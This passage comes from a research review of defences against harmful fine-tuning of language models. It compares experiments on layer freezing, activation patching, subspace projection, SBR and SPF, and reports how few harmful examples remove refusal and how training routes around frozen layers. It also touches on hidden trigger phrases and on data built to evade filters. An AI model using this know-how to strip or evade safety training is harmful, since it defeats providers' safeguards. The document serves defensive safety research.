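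The two measures differ because Llama Guard rates some answers as safe even though they contain no refusal phrase. Across the six models, Lee and colleagues counted 131 such answers out of 1,800 (7%) without a freeze and 535 (30%) with the lower layers frozen. With the freeze, the share ranged from 9% in Llama to 54% in OLMo-2-13B.

Only one of these 535 answers failed the team's checks for repetitive or incoherent text, and the median length was 55 words. Two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the fine-tuned Llama repeated the request and added that this is highly illegal and unethical.

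The freeze preserved part of the model's safety training that counting refusal phrases does not detect. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model to start every answer as if it were going to comply, while the frozen layers still passed on the information that the request was harmful. The experiment does not test this explanation. A provider could not rely on this protection, since about seven in ten answers across the six models were still unsafe.

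### Retesting the published safety layers

Lee and colleagues also tested the bands of middle layers that Li and colleagues had published for four older models. They used ordinary fine-tuning instead of LoRA, as in the original experiment, with 100 harmful examples. The matched freeze covered an equally wide band higher up. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Frozen band | Before attack | No freeze | Band frozen | Matched freeze |
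|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the band helped noticeably only in Gemma, and even there the matched freeze did better in one of the three runs. Gemma's unsafe rate also fell, from 85–95% to 66–80%. In the other three models, the ranges of unsafe rates with and without the freeze overlap.

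In the original experiment, the same freeze kept all four models refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The training data are the obvious reason for the difference, because the retest used only harmful answers and the main tests in the original experiment used none.

The closest comparison is with the original tests that mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. With 100 harmful examples and the band frozen, Llama-2 and Phi-3 answered only about a quarter of harmful requests. In the retest, both models refused 10% or less after training on the same number of harmful examples. But the retest was a stronger attack. Without a freeze, Llama-2 refused nearly half of harmful requests after the original mixture, but at most 13% after the retest. The two teams also used different harmful examples and training settings.

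The two experiments are therefore compatible, since freezing the safety layers worked against data that pushed the model weakly towards compliance but failed against data that pushed it strongly. Lee and colleagues report no test of the published bands with fewer than 100 harmful examples, so it is unclear whether freezing these narrow bands would work against five or ten.

### Leaving only a few layers free

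Freezing about half of a model failed. Lee and colleagues also tested freezing nearly all of it, again with 100 harmful examples.

When only the bottom four layers could be trained, refusal fell to 0–32% in all six models, and unsafe rates were 50–95%. This is evidence against any freeze that covers only middle layers, including the published safety layers, because the attacker can still train those four layers and others.

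With only the top four layers trainable, refusal disappeared almost completely in four models. OLMo-2-7B kept 10% to 16%, and OLMo-2-13B kept 57% to 69%. The unsafe rates were more encouraging, at 12% or lower in both OLMo models and Qwen and 3% to 28% in Tulu, but Llama still gave unsafe answers to 70% to 75% of harmful requests.

When only the last layer was trained, OLMo-2-13B refused at least 90% of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers in any of the three runs. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%. The other four models refused 13% or less, but one of them, Qwen, had an unsafe rate of only 0% to 3%. Judged by unsafe rate, freezing everything except the last layer worked in three of the six models.

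It is unclear whether such a freeze would be useful, because the team did not measure how well a model with so few trainable layers learns an ordinary task. A customer who can train only one layer may get little out of fine-tuning. The results also differ too much between models for a provider to assume that a freeze that worked on OLMo would work on Llama.

### Five, ten and twenty-five harmful examples

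At lower doses, freezing the layers up to the transition depth did preserve refusal in several models. The useful comparisons are those in which the attack succeeds without a freeze, and the dose needed for this differs between models. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Harmful examples | Before attack | No freeze | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
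| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

(The team attacked OLMo-2-13B with five and ten examples, but neither attack succeeded without a freeze, so there was nothing for the freeze to prevent.)

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze preserved nearly all refusals, far more than the matched freeze did. This is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters. In Yi, the matched freeze worked almost as well, so the benefit there may come simply from training only eight of the 48 layers.

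The freeze on Llama also held at ten examples but had failed by 25. Five examples were enough for an attack without the freeze, so the freeze at least doubled the number needed. A partial freeze should be expected to cause this kind of delay. The limit varies by model, since OLMo-2-7B still refused at least 95% of harmful requests after 25 examples.

Each run went through its examples the same number of times, so runs with more examples also had more training steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a freeze that holds against five examples would still hold if training on them continued longer.

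### A few harmful examples in ordinary data

A customer's data would rarely consist only of harmful examples, and a provider could simply reject data that did. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and varied the share that was harmful. They compared no freeze, a freeze of layers 0 to 17, and the matched freeze:

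| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, matched freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5%, the model answered nearly everything without the freeze, but still refused most harmful requests with it. This was not because the model had become more likely to refuse any request. Llama refused 6% of a set of harmless questions with alarming wording before fine-tuning, and none afterwards.

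With the freeze, the customer would still get most of what they wanted from the training. The average error on unseen Alpaca examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it. At the midpoints of these ranges, the model with the freeze achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement seen without it. With the matched freeze, the error fell further, to about 1.36, but refusal collapsed.

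The experiment supports freezing most strongly when only a small share of the training data is harmful. A company might fine-tune a model on its support conversations without noticing that a few contain harmful answers. Without a freeze, five bad examples in a hundred could remove nearly all of the model's refusals. With the lower layers frozen, the model would keep most of its refusals.

It is less clear what counts as "a few" in a bigger dataset. Every mixture had 100 examples, so the number and share of harmful examples rose together. The 5% mixture had five harmful examples, which Llama's freeze also resisted on their own. The 15% mixture had 15, between the ten it resisted and the 25 it did not. The number alone could therefore explain the whole pattern.

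Li and colleagues used about ten times as many ordinary examples, and their results suggest that the share of harmful examples matters more than the number. Their freeze prevented most of the damage from 50 harmful examples, just under 5% of the data, but little of the damage from 200, or about 17%. In both experiments, the freeze mostly worked at around 5% and mostly failed at around 15%, even though one used at least ten times as many harmful examples as the other. The experiments also differed in their models, frozen layers and training step sizes, so this agreement could be a coincidence.

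It matters to a provider whether the outcome depends on the share of harmful examples in the training data or on their number. If the share matters, 25 harmful examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones should be fairly safe under a freeze. If the number matters, those 25 might be enough to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Training on the same 25 harmful examples with different amounts of ordinary data would help settle the question, but neither team reports such a test.

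An attacker can defeat the freeze by adding more harmful examples. When 15% of the examples were harmful, the freeze preserved little refusal, and at 35% it preserved almost none. Combining the freeze with a filter on uploaded data could help. Suppose an attacker uploads 1,000 examples, 350 of them harmful, and the filter catches nine out of ten harmful ones. That leaves 35 harmful examples out of 685, or about 5%. If the share of harmful examples is what matters, the freeze could then protect the model, though neither measure would have been enough alone.

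The attacker could respond with examples that look harmless to the filter but still teach the model to comply. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using examples with agreeable openings, and their freeze resisted it well. But those examples were not designed to defeat a freeze, and Lee and colleagues trained only on openly harmful answers and ordinary ones. Freezing is still untested against data designed to get past both defences.

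## How the damage moves to other layers

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples ended refusal in all six models even with the lower layers frozen, so it must have done so by changing the layers above. To look for those changes, Lee and colleagues repeated their activation patching on the models attacked under a freeze. They measured the transition depth, the layer at which patching in the original model's hidden state restores at least half of the recoverable refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

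### Five freezes on Llama

The team attacked Llama with five freezes, each starting at the bottom layer and reaching higher than the last. After each attack they measured the transition depth again, using 100 harmful requests:

| Frozen layers | Where the transition could lie | Where it lay in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–31 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 6–31 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 12–31 | 18, 15, 18 |
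| 0–17 | 18–31 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 24–31 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 28–31 | 30 or 31 |

The middle column follows from the method. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the original and attacked models are identical up to layer 17, so swapping their hidden states there changes nothing. At the last layer, the inserted state determines the original model's output, so refusal returns in full. The transition must lie between these two points. Freezing the layers therefore guaranteed that it would move from layer 15 to a later layer, and the experiment could only show how much later.

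The damage moved much further than the freeze required. Layer 18 was not frozen, but patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 brought back almost no refusals. The transition is still at layer 27 or 28 if the threshold is a quarter or three quarters instead of one half.

With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15 in all three runs, although it could have moved because training could change any of the other 26 layers. Training apparently ends refusal at its usual depth as long as the layers there are not frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 11 gave an intermediate result, with patching at layer 15 restoring refusal to between 5% and 67%, depending on the run. The largest freeze is weak evidence about location because it left only four possible layers.

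### Changes that training does not make without a freeze

Poppi and colleagues' experiment on individual weights did not show whether freezing causes training to use a new pathway or to rely more on one already in use. Lee and colleagues' patching can show which happens when layers are frozen, because it combines original lower layers with attacked upper layers.

After the attack without a freeze, patching at layer 18 restored refusal to 90–93%, so the attack's changes to layers 19 to 31 were far from enough to end refusal. After the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, patching at layer 24 restored almost no refusal, so the changes to layers 25 to 31 were enough. Under the freeze, the changes to the top seven layers had a far larger effect than the changes to the top thirteen had without it. For Llama's layers, this is good evidence that the freeze altered what training did and that the pathway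 was not already sufficient in an ordinary attack.

Part of the difference is the size of the updates. The total update shrank to 0.55 times its usual size, while the average update per free matrix grew to 1.57 times. Both figures seem to come from the largest freeze, which left four of the 32 layers free. If each free matrix had changed only as much as usual, the total would have been √(4/32), or about 0.35, times its usual size. The larger updates per matrix raised it to about 0.55 (0.35 × 1.57), so training partly made up for the frozen layers by changing the free ones more.

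With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the increase was smaller. When the team trained all the free weights instead of using LoRA, the average matrix changed by 9% to 25% more than without a freeze. It is unclear whether this increase is enough to explain the result or whether the upper layers also changed in a different direction. One could check by enlarging the upper-layer changes from the attack without a freeze by a quarter and seeing whether the model still refuses, but the paper reports no such test.

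The size of the changes is a poor guide to where refusal breaks. In four models, Lee and colleagues measured the depth below which three quarters of the squared update lay. When the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 100, that depth moved upwards, but the average transition depth stayed the same.

### Patching in the opposite direction

The team also inserted the attacked model's hidden state into the original model to see where this would stop it from refusing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that inserting the original state shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while inserting the damaged state shows what is necessary to maintain it. The results can differ, for instance when a model has a backup for the part under test.

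Replacing the original model's states with those from the Llama model attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen lowered the original model's refusal rate from 93–95% to zero at layers 28, 30 and 31. The zero at layer 31 is automatic, because the state at the last layer determines the answer, so the original model produces the attacked model's answers. As a control, states from a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data left refusal at 70–85% at the same three layers. Fine-tuning itself therefore had some effect on refusal, but the harmful examples caused most of the drop.

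On Llama, layer 28 was the lowest free layer the team tested in this direction. The result shows that the changes to layers 18 to 28 were enough to end refusal, but changes to fewer layers might have been enough too. Since the changes to layers 25 to 31 were also enough, the damage was probably spread over many layers and greater than the attack needed. A transition depth of 27 or 28 means that the changes above those layers can't end refusal by themselves, not that those two layers contain all the damage.

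The tests on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B locate the damage more precisely because they covered the layers just above the freeze. Tulu's freeze ended at layer 15. The original Tulu refused every request in this test. Inserting the attacked model's state at layer 16 lowered refusal to 88–90%, at layer 17 to 28–47%, and at layer 18 to 12–25%. Training had changed sixteen layers, but the changes to the first three were enough to end most of Tulu's refusals.

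### Shorter moves in the other five models

Lee and colleagues tested one freeze on each of the other models:

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition, no freeze | Transition, frozen | Layers above the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 15, 15, 15 | 17, 17, 17 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15, 15, 18 | 18, 18, 18 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19, 19, 19 | 23, 22, 23 | 2–3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 31, 31, 31 | 35, 36, 40 | 4–9 |
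| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 36, 40, 40 | 43, 43, 43 | 4 |

These results are weaker evidence of relocation than Llama's. The freeze forced Tulu's transition to move to at least layer 16, and it moved to 17. In one OLMo-2-7B run and two Yi runs, the measured transition was already above the boundary without a freeze, so the freeze did not force it to move. The depths without a freeze were also measured more coarsely, at intervals of three to five layers, so small differences are hard to interpret.

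Restoring the first unfrozen layer brought back less than half of the refusal in every model. Training had also damaged other layers, so a provider could not fix the problem by freezing one more layer.

Llama and Tulu started from the same base model and their freezes ended only two layers apart, yet Llama's transition moved ten or more layers above the freeze and Tulu's moved two. The difference probably comes from their later training, although nobody has identified what in that training matters. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, also found large differences between models. The layer where harmful and harmless requests separated most strongly ranged from near the bottom to near the top, and the direction whose removal most clearly weakened refusal also varied. A depth measured on one model is therefore little help with another, even a closely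 related one.

### When only one layer can change

If the transition moves, a provider might freeze the layers up to its new depth and measure again. On Llama, harmful fine-tuning still removed refusal when 28, 30, or 31 of the 32 layers were frozen.

The attacks with only four free layers had already shown how little of a model training needs to change. The team also left just one layer free, at the top or at the bottom:

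| Model | Refusal, top layer free | Unsafe, top layer free | Refusal, bottom layer free | Unsafe, bottom layer free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–3% | 45–62% | 1–3% | 88–95% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–4% | 51–61% | 0–11% | 70–85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7–10% | 0–3% | 20–28% | 39–56% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 6–11% | 29–59% | 0–22% | 69–97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66–73% | 3–5% | 11–70% | 18–55% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 90–96% | 0% | 58–96% | 1–24% |

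In Llama, changing only the lowest layer did nearly as much harm as changing all 32 layers, because changing the lowest layer alters the input to every other layer.

The top layer is also effective because it can cancel the refusal signal from all earlier layers at once. Researchers can often end refusal by removing a single direction, called the refusal direction, from a model's hidden states. Lee and colleagues found that removing it at the top layer alone was enough, so the signal is still there just before the model picks its words. A LessWrong forum post, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, reports that many layers of Llama-3.1-8B contribute to this signal. Removing each layer's own refusal direction from every layer except layer 12 worked as well as doing so in all 32 layers. This redundancy protects refusal against damage to any one contributing layer, but the top layer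 receives the sum of all the contributions.

### No refusal, but little harm

Every model had a lower unsafe rate with only the top layer free than with only the bottom layer free, and the ranges never overlapped. Qwen was the extreme case, with few refusals but almost no unsafe answers when only its top layer was free.

The frozen layers may still pass on information that the request is harmful, as they may have done under the smaller freezes. Changing the last layer may suppress stock phrases such as "I cannot" more easily than it produces a usable harmful answer. This is speculation, because the paper doesn't describe what Qwen wrote in these runs. The answers could be warnings, evasions or something useless.

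Freezing more layers doesn't reliably lower the unsafe rate. Tulu gave unsafe answers to 8–20% of harmful requests with its top two layers unfrozen, but to 51–61% with only the top one unfrozen. Lee and colleagues don't explain this reversal. A provider who wanted to rely on freezing would have to test the exact set of frozen layers on the exact model.

### Why the OLMo models held out

With two top layers unfrozen, OLMo-2-7B still refused 33–50% of harmful requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 71–78%, while the other four models refused at most 13%. Lee and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it.

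The number of free weights explains at most part of this. With one free layer, OLMo-2-13B kept most of its refusals whether the layer was at the top or the bottom, so one layer may be too little for this attack. But with two free layers, position mattered a lot, and refusal fell to 1–3% when they were at the bottom. A lack of trainable weights also can't explain why Llama was so much weaker, since a layer of either OLMo model has at least as many as a Llama layer.

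Safety training is not an obvious cause either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OLMo 2 chat models were trained with a version of the Tülu 3 recipe, which also produced Tulu-3-8B. Tulu lost nearly all its refusals when only its last layer could change. But the OLMo models also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning, which the Tulu version in this experiment had not reached.

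The architecture offers a more promising explanation. Language models regularly rescale their hidden states to keep the numbers in a manageable range, a step called normalisation. Llama does this before each attention or feed-forward part, and OLMo 2 does it afterwards:

Llama: new state = state + part(normalise(state))

OLMo 2: new state = state + normalise(part(state))

OLMo 2 normalises a list z of d numbers by computing

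normalise(z) = g × z / √(average of the squared entries of z)

where g is a list of fixed scaling factors, one per entry. However large z becomes, the result can't be longer than √d times the largest factor in g. LoRA left g unchanged in these attacks. Each part of an OLMo layer could therefore change the direction of what it added to the hidden state, but it couldn't exceed a fixed size. A Llama layer has no such limit, so a single one can in principle add a vector large enough to outweigh everything below it.

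If this is the reason, refusal in the OLMo models should weaken gradually as more top layers become free, because each adds a limited amount, and it did. OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96% of harmful requests with one top layer free, 71–78% with two and 57–69% with four. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 66–73%, 33–50% and 10–16%. The same prediction doesn't apply to the bottom layers, because a small change there passes through dozens of layers that can amplify it. However, other limits on what a layer can do would produce a similar gradual decline, and two related models are a small sample.

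How these models represent refusal suggests the opposite, if anything. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the original and attacked hidden states and put back only its main direction. In OLMo-2-13B this restored at least 89% of the refusals that the full state restored, compared with at most 39% in Llama. A signal concentrated in one direction should be easier for a single layer to cancel, yet OLMo-2-13B resisted most. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusals in the newer OLMo-3-7B used only a narrow part of the model's moral content, a single direction for harm, while Llama's drew on that content more broadly. But about three quarters of what drove OLMo-3's refusals lay outside the moral content, so this finding doesn't show that its refusal signal as a whole is concentrated in one direction.

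Researchers could test the architectural explanation by training two small models that differ only in where they normalise, then attacking both with one layer free. A check that needs less compute would be to repeat the OLMo attacks with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the scaling factors in g and so raise the limit. Lee and colleagues used only LoRA and at most 100 harmful examples in their tests with one to four free layers, so an attacker with more data or full access to the free layer might still end refusal in OLMo-2-13B.

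## Restricting the directions in which weights may change

Wei and colleagues froze individual weights in Llama 2 but saw no easy way to freeze directions. Later teams froze directions using a projection, with conflicting results. In one set of experiments, blocking the directions associated with safety training reduced usefulness and gave no special protection. In another, three models trained on 100 harmful examples stayed about as safe as before.

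### How to block a direction

Suppose the columns of U are the directions a defender wants to protect, perpendicular and of length one. With P = UUᵀ, the training program blocks them by removing their part of each update Δ:

allowed update = (I − P)Δ

If each protected direction is a single weight, I − P has the same effect as the freezing mask, so freezing is a special case of blocking.

A block is only as good as the defender's estimate of the directions. For example, a model might have two weights and a refusal score that depends only on the first, so that lowering that weight by 1 lowers the score by 1. Suppose the defender estimates the important direction as u = (0.8, 0.6), which is about 37 degrees from the true direction, (1, 0). Then P = uuᵀ has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and I − P has rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64).

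With this block, a harmful training step of (−1, 0) becomes (−0.36, 0.48). The new step has no component along u, because 0.8 × (−0.36) + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, but it still lowers the refusal score by 0.36. If the score starts at 2, harmful fine-tuning ends refusal after six steps instead of two. If the estimate were only 10 degrees off, each step would lower the score by 0.03, and refusal would last 67 steps.

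Real models are harder to protect than this because different harmful requests depend on different directions, and these directions shift as the weights change. Blocking 10 of 4,096 directions also leaves 99.8% of them open, and training can use any open direction with a nonzero gradient, just as it can use any unfrozen weight.

Projecting a weight matrix's update on the left, as (I − P)Δ, limits what the update can add to the outgoing hidden state, while projecting it on the right, as Δ(I − P), limits which parts of the incoming hidden state it can act on. If the defender projects at every training step, later steps can compensate by using the directions that are still allowed. Projecting only the finished update prevents this, but it can also remove useful learning that would have used the allowed directions if the projection had been applied during training.

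### Looking for a subspace that holds only safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that matter only for safety. If such directions existed, a defender could block weight changes along them without making fine-tuning less useful.

The team used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to get the alignment update. The main directions of this update are the obvious candidates for a safety subspace.

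They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay in the candidate subspace and added it to the aligned model. For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size. They measured learning by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harm by having GPT-4o-mini score responses to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

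The share of the harmful update's squared size inside this subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for the maths update and for random subspaces. The harmful update was therefore not concentrated in these directions, which is evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning mainly reverses the alignment update.

The directions did differ in how strongly they affected behaviour. When the team kept half of them, the results for the two largest models were:

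| Part of the update kept | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, harm | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Random half | 25% | 2.09–2.15 | 74–75% | 1.48–1.53 |
| Main alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 | 76% | 1.66 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 | 81% | 2.12 |

(The maths columns come from the models trained on maths and the harm columns from those trained on harmful examples.)

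The alignment directions reproduced more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model, whether useful or harmful. They describe the two effects as equally amplified, but their figures for Llama-2-7B leave some doubt. The alignment half reproduced 52% of the rise in harm, compared with 21% to 25% for a random half. For the gain in maths accuracy, the figures were 60% and 50%. The alignment directions may therefore have some special connection with safety, but accuracies rounded to a whole percentage point are too coarse to settle the matter.

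Blocking means removing a subspace, so the team also tested removal. They trained the models on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, with harmful data making up 20%, and then took the alignment directions out of the finished update. The more directions they removed, the less harmful the models became, and the less maths they had learned. Removing alignment directions cost more maths ability than removing random ones and reduced harm at a similar rate. (This result rests on the paper's text and graphs. The accompanying table has the caption of the keeping experiment, and its numbers fit that caption.)

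A defender who blocked these directions would therefore do no better than one who blocked random directions, and would sacrifice more. The same trade-off appeared when the team projected one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, so it did not arise from mixing good layers with bad ones.

### How much the updates overlap

The main directions of the alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For each update they took the directions that hold most of its squared size, and put them into a matrix Q. The overlap between two updates is

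overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / (the smaller number of directions)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 100/4,096, or 0.02.

If a safety subspace existed, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap more than other pairs do. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update. In the models that the team safety-tuned itself from the base versions, the maths update overlapped most with the safety update.

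This is weaker evidence than the removal test. The maths and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and come from short runs with the same settings, so they could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their content. The overlap score also covers only the largest directions, so it could miss a safety direction that made up 1% of an update's squared size, even if that direction determined whether the model refused.

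Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model can have a refusal direction, but they dispute that such directions form a subspace that encodes only safety and stays valid when the weights change. Their conclusion that subspace defences face fundamental limits goes further than their experiments support, because they projected weight updates after training had finished and used subspaces fixed in advance. A defence that recalculates its directions during training could behave differently.

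### Harmful training in random directions

Blocking also fails if harmful training can succeed in almost any direction. To test this, the researchers behind *Safety Anchor* restricted the attack itself. They used LoRA of rank one, in which the update to each matrix is

Δ = BAᵀ

where A and B are single columns of numbers. They drew A at random and froze it, so that training could change only B. For a hidden state h, such an update adds (A · h) × B to the matrix's output. In other words, it measures how far h points along A and adds that multiple of B.

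The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data with eight different random choices of A. Each time, a moderation model classified more than 65% of the answers to harmful requests as harmful. Ordinary LoRA training on a mixture with 10% harmful examples gave 67.8% in the same paper, so the restriction does not seem to have weakened the attack much. The eight updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01. The researchers infer that many independent weight changes can make a model harmful, and that a defence which blocks particular directions leaves the others available.

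All eight attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that harmful training doesn't depend on one special input direction. If a defender blocked the A that one attack had used, the next attack could use another. The restriction was also looser than "rank one" suggests, because B has 4,096 entries for a typical matrix in this model. If the team adapted all the matrices inside the layers, as in their main experiments, about 1.4 million numbers stayed trainable.

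The evidence that the routes are independent is much weaker. The cosine similarity of two such updates to a single matrix is the similarity of their A columns times the similarity of their B columns. Two random columns of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the updates had to be nearly perpendicular whatever training did to B. Poppi and colleagues' finding of zero overlap between two sets of weights had the same weakness.

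All eight attacks could even have learned the same B, for example one that cancels the refusal direction. They would then differ only in what triggers them, and a defender could stop them all by blocking that one output direction. Comparing the B columns would show whether this happened, but the reported similarities are between whole updates.

### Anchoring the final hidden state

The defence that *Safety Anchor* proposes, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), places no limit on weight directions. It acts on the final hidden state, the last list of numbers before the model picks a word. The model scores each possible next token t as

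score(t) = h · wₜ

where h is the final hidden state and wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. However training changes the layers below, it can affect the answer only through h.

Before fine-tuning, the provider records the final hidden states that the aligned model produces at the end of a few harmful requests, called anchors. During fine-tuning, the training program minimises

training loss + λ × average squared distance from the recorded states

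where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used eight anchors and λ = 50.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the 700 to 1,000 training examples. The average unsafe rate was 70.7% without a defence and 5.7% with SBR, while average task performance stayed at 78%. On one task, a single anchor reduced the unsafe rate to about 6%. With 30% harmful examples, or 300 in total, the unsafe rates were 7.3% for Llama, 6.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% for Gemma-1.1-7B.

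SBR depends on applying its penalty at the last layer. When the team applied the same penalty at layer 2 of Llama, the unsafe rate was 76.8%. It was still 55.9% at layer 30 and fell to 5.8% only at the last layer. This fits the layer-freezing results of Lee and colleagues, in which training bypassed the protected layers by changing the layers above them.

Limiting how far hidden states drift overall did not work either. In another test, the team penalised the average drift across all layers while training on harmful data. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed about the same, but the unsafe rate rose from 12% to 59%. The overall amount of drift seems to matter less than where the hidden states stay fixed and for which requests.

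The state at the end of a request determines only the first token of the answer, and SBR's penalty doesn't directly fix the states that follow. Still, the low unsafe rates show that the protection usually extended to the rest of the answer. SBR also withstood training with a hidden trigger phrase, and the unsafe rate was 4.7% when the trigger was present. But these results don't cover attackers who design their data around the penalty.

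### Recomputing the blocked directions at every step

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest reply to the claim that blocking directions of weight change can't work. Its method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), calculates a new projection at each training step.

The training program computes two gradients, one on the customer's data and one on a single example of a refusal. If the two don't conflict, it takes the ordinary step. If the customer's data would push the weights against refusal, the program finds the main directions of the refusal gradient in each matrix, usually about ten, and removes them from the step:

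allowed gradient = G − UUᵀG

Here G is the gradient on the customer's data, written as a matrix, and the columns of U are the main directions of the refusal gradient.

Ten directions are enough for this because the refusal gradient is unusually concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, its ten largest directions accounted for 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for a maths gradient and 35% for a code gradient. The directions from one refusal example also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a whole batch.

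Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples and, separately, on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the data five times. The unsafe rates were:

| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
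| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% |

SPF made the models almost as useful as ordinary fine-tuning did. Llama's maths accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.7% with SPF and to 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The models trained on maths with SPF also became safer than they were before training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the one-sided rule, which keeps the steps that strengthen refusal and trims those that weaken it.

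These results against 100 harmful examples are much better than any layer freeze achieved, and they seem to conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. Differences between the methods could explain the conflict. SPF takes its directions from the refusal gradient of the current model, while Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from a fixed alignment update. SPF also blocks far fewer directions, and does so during training, so the model can still learn maths by changing its weights in other directions.

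It is less clear why the model doesn't also learn harmful answers by another route. Zhang and colleagues prove that the projection slows learning by a factor of about r/(r − k), where r is the number of rows in a matrix and k is the number of blocked directions. For 4,096 rows and ten blocked directions, the factor is only 1.002. If the same factor applied to harmful data, the model would learn harmful answers almost as fast as it would without a defence.

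But the proof assumes that the blocked directions are random relative to the training gradient. This assumption fails for harmful data, because the team found that the harmful gradient points strongly against the refusal gradient. The projection may therefore remove most of what the model could learn from the harmful examples. The training error on those 100 examples would show how much the model still learned, but the main text reports only the resulting models' safety and their scores on general knowledge tests.

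The second proof sets an upper bound on how much the model's error on the refusal example can grow. It assumes that each allowed step is exactly perpendicular to the refusal gradient, so only small curvature effects remain. But blocking ten directions in Llama leaves 15% of the refusal gradient's squared size unprotected, so the steps aren't quite perpendicular. Their small component along the gradient could add up over a long training run, as in the two-weight example.

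The team also tested longer runs of up to 20 passes through the data. After 20 passes, ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples made all three models 100% unsafe. According to the paper, SPF brought the unsafe rate close to zero on every dataset. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's unsafe rate of 24.0% after five passes through the harmful data, unless further harmful training made the model safer.

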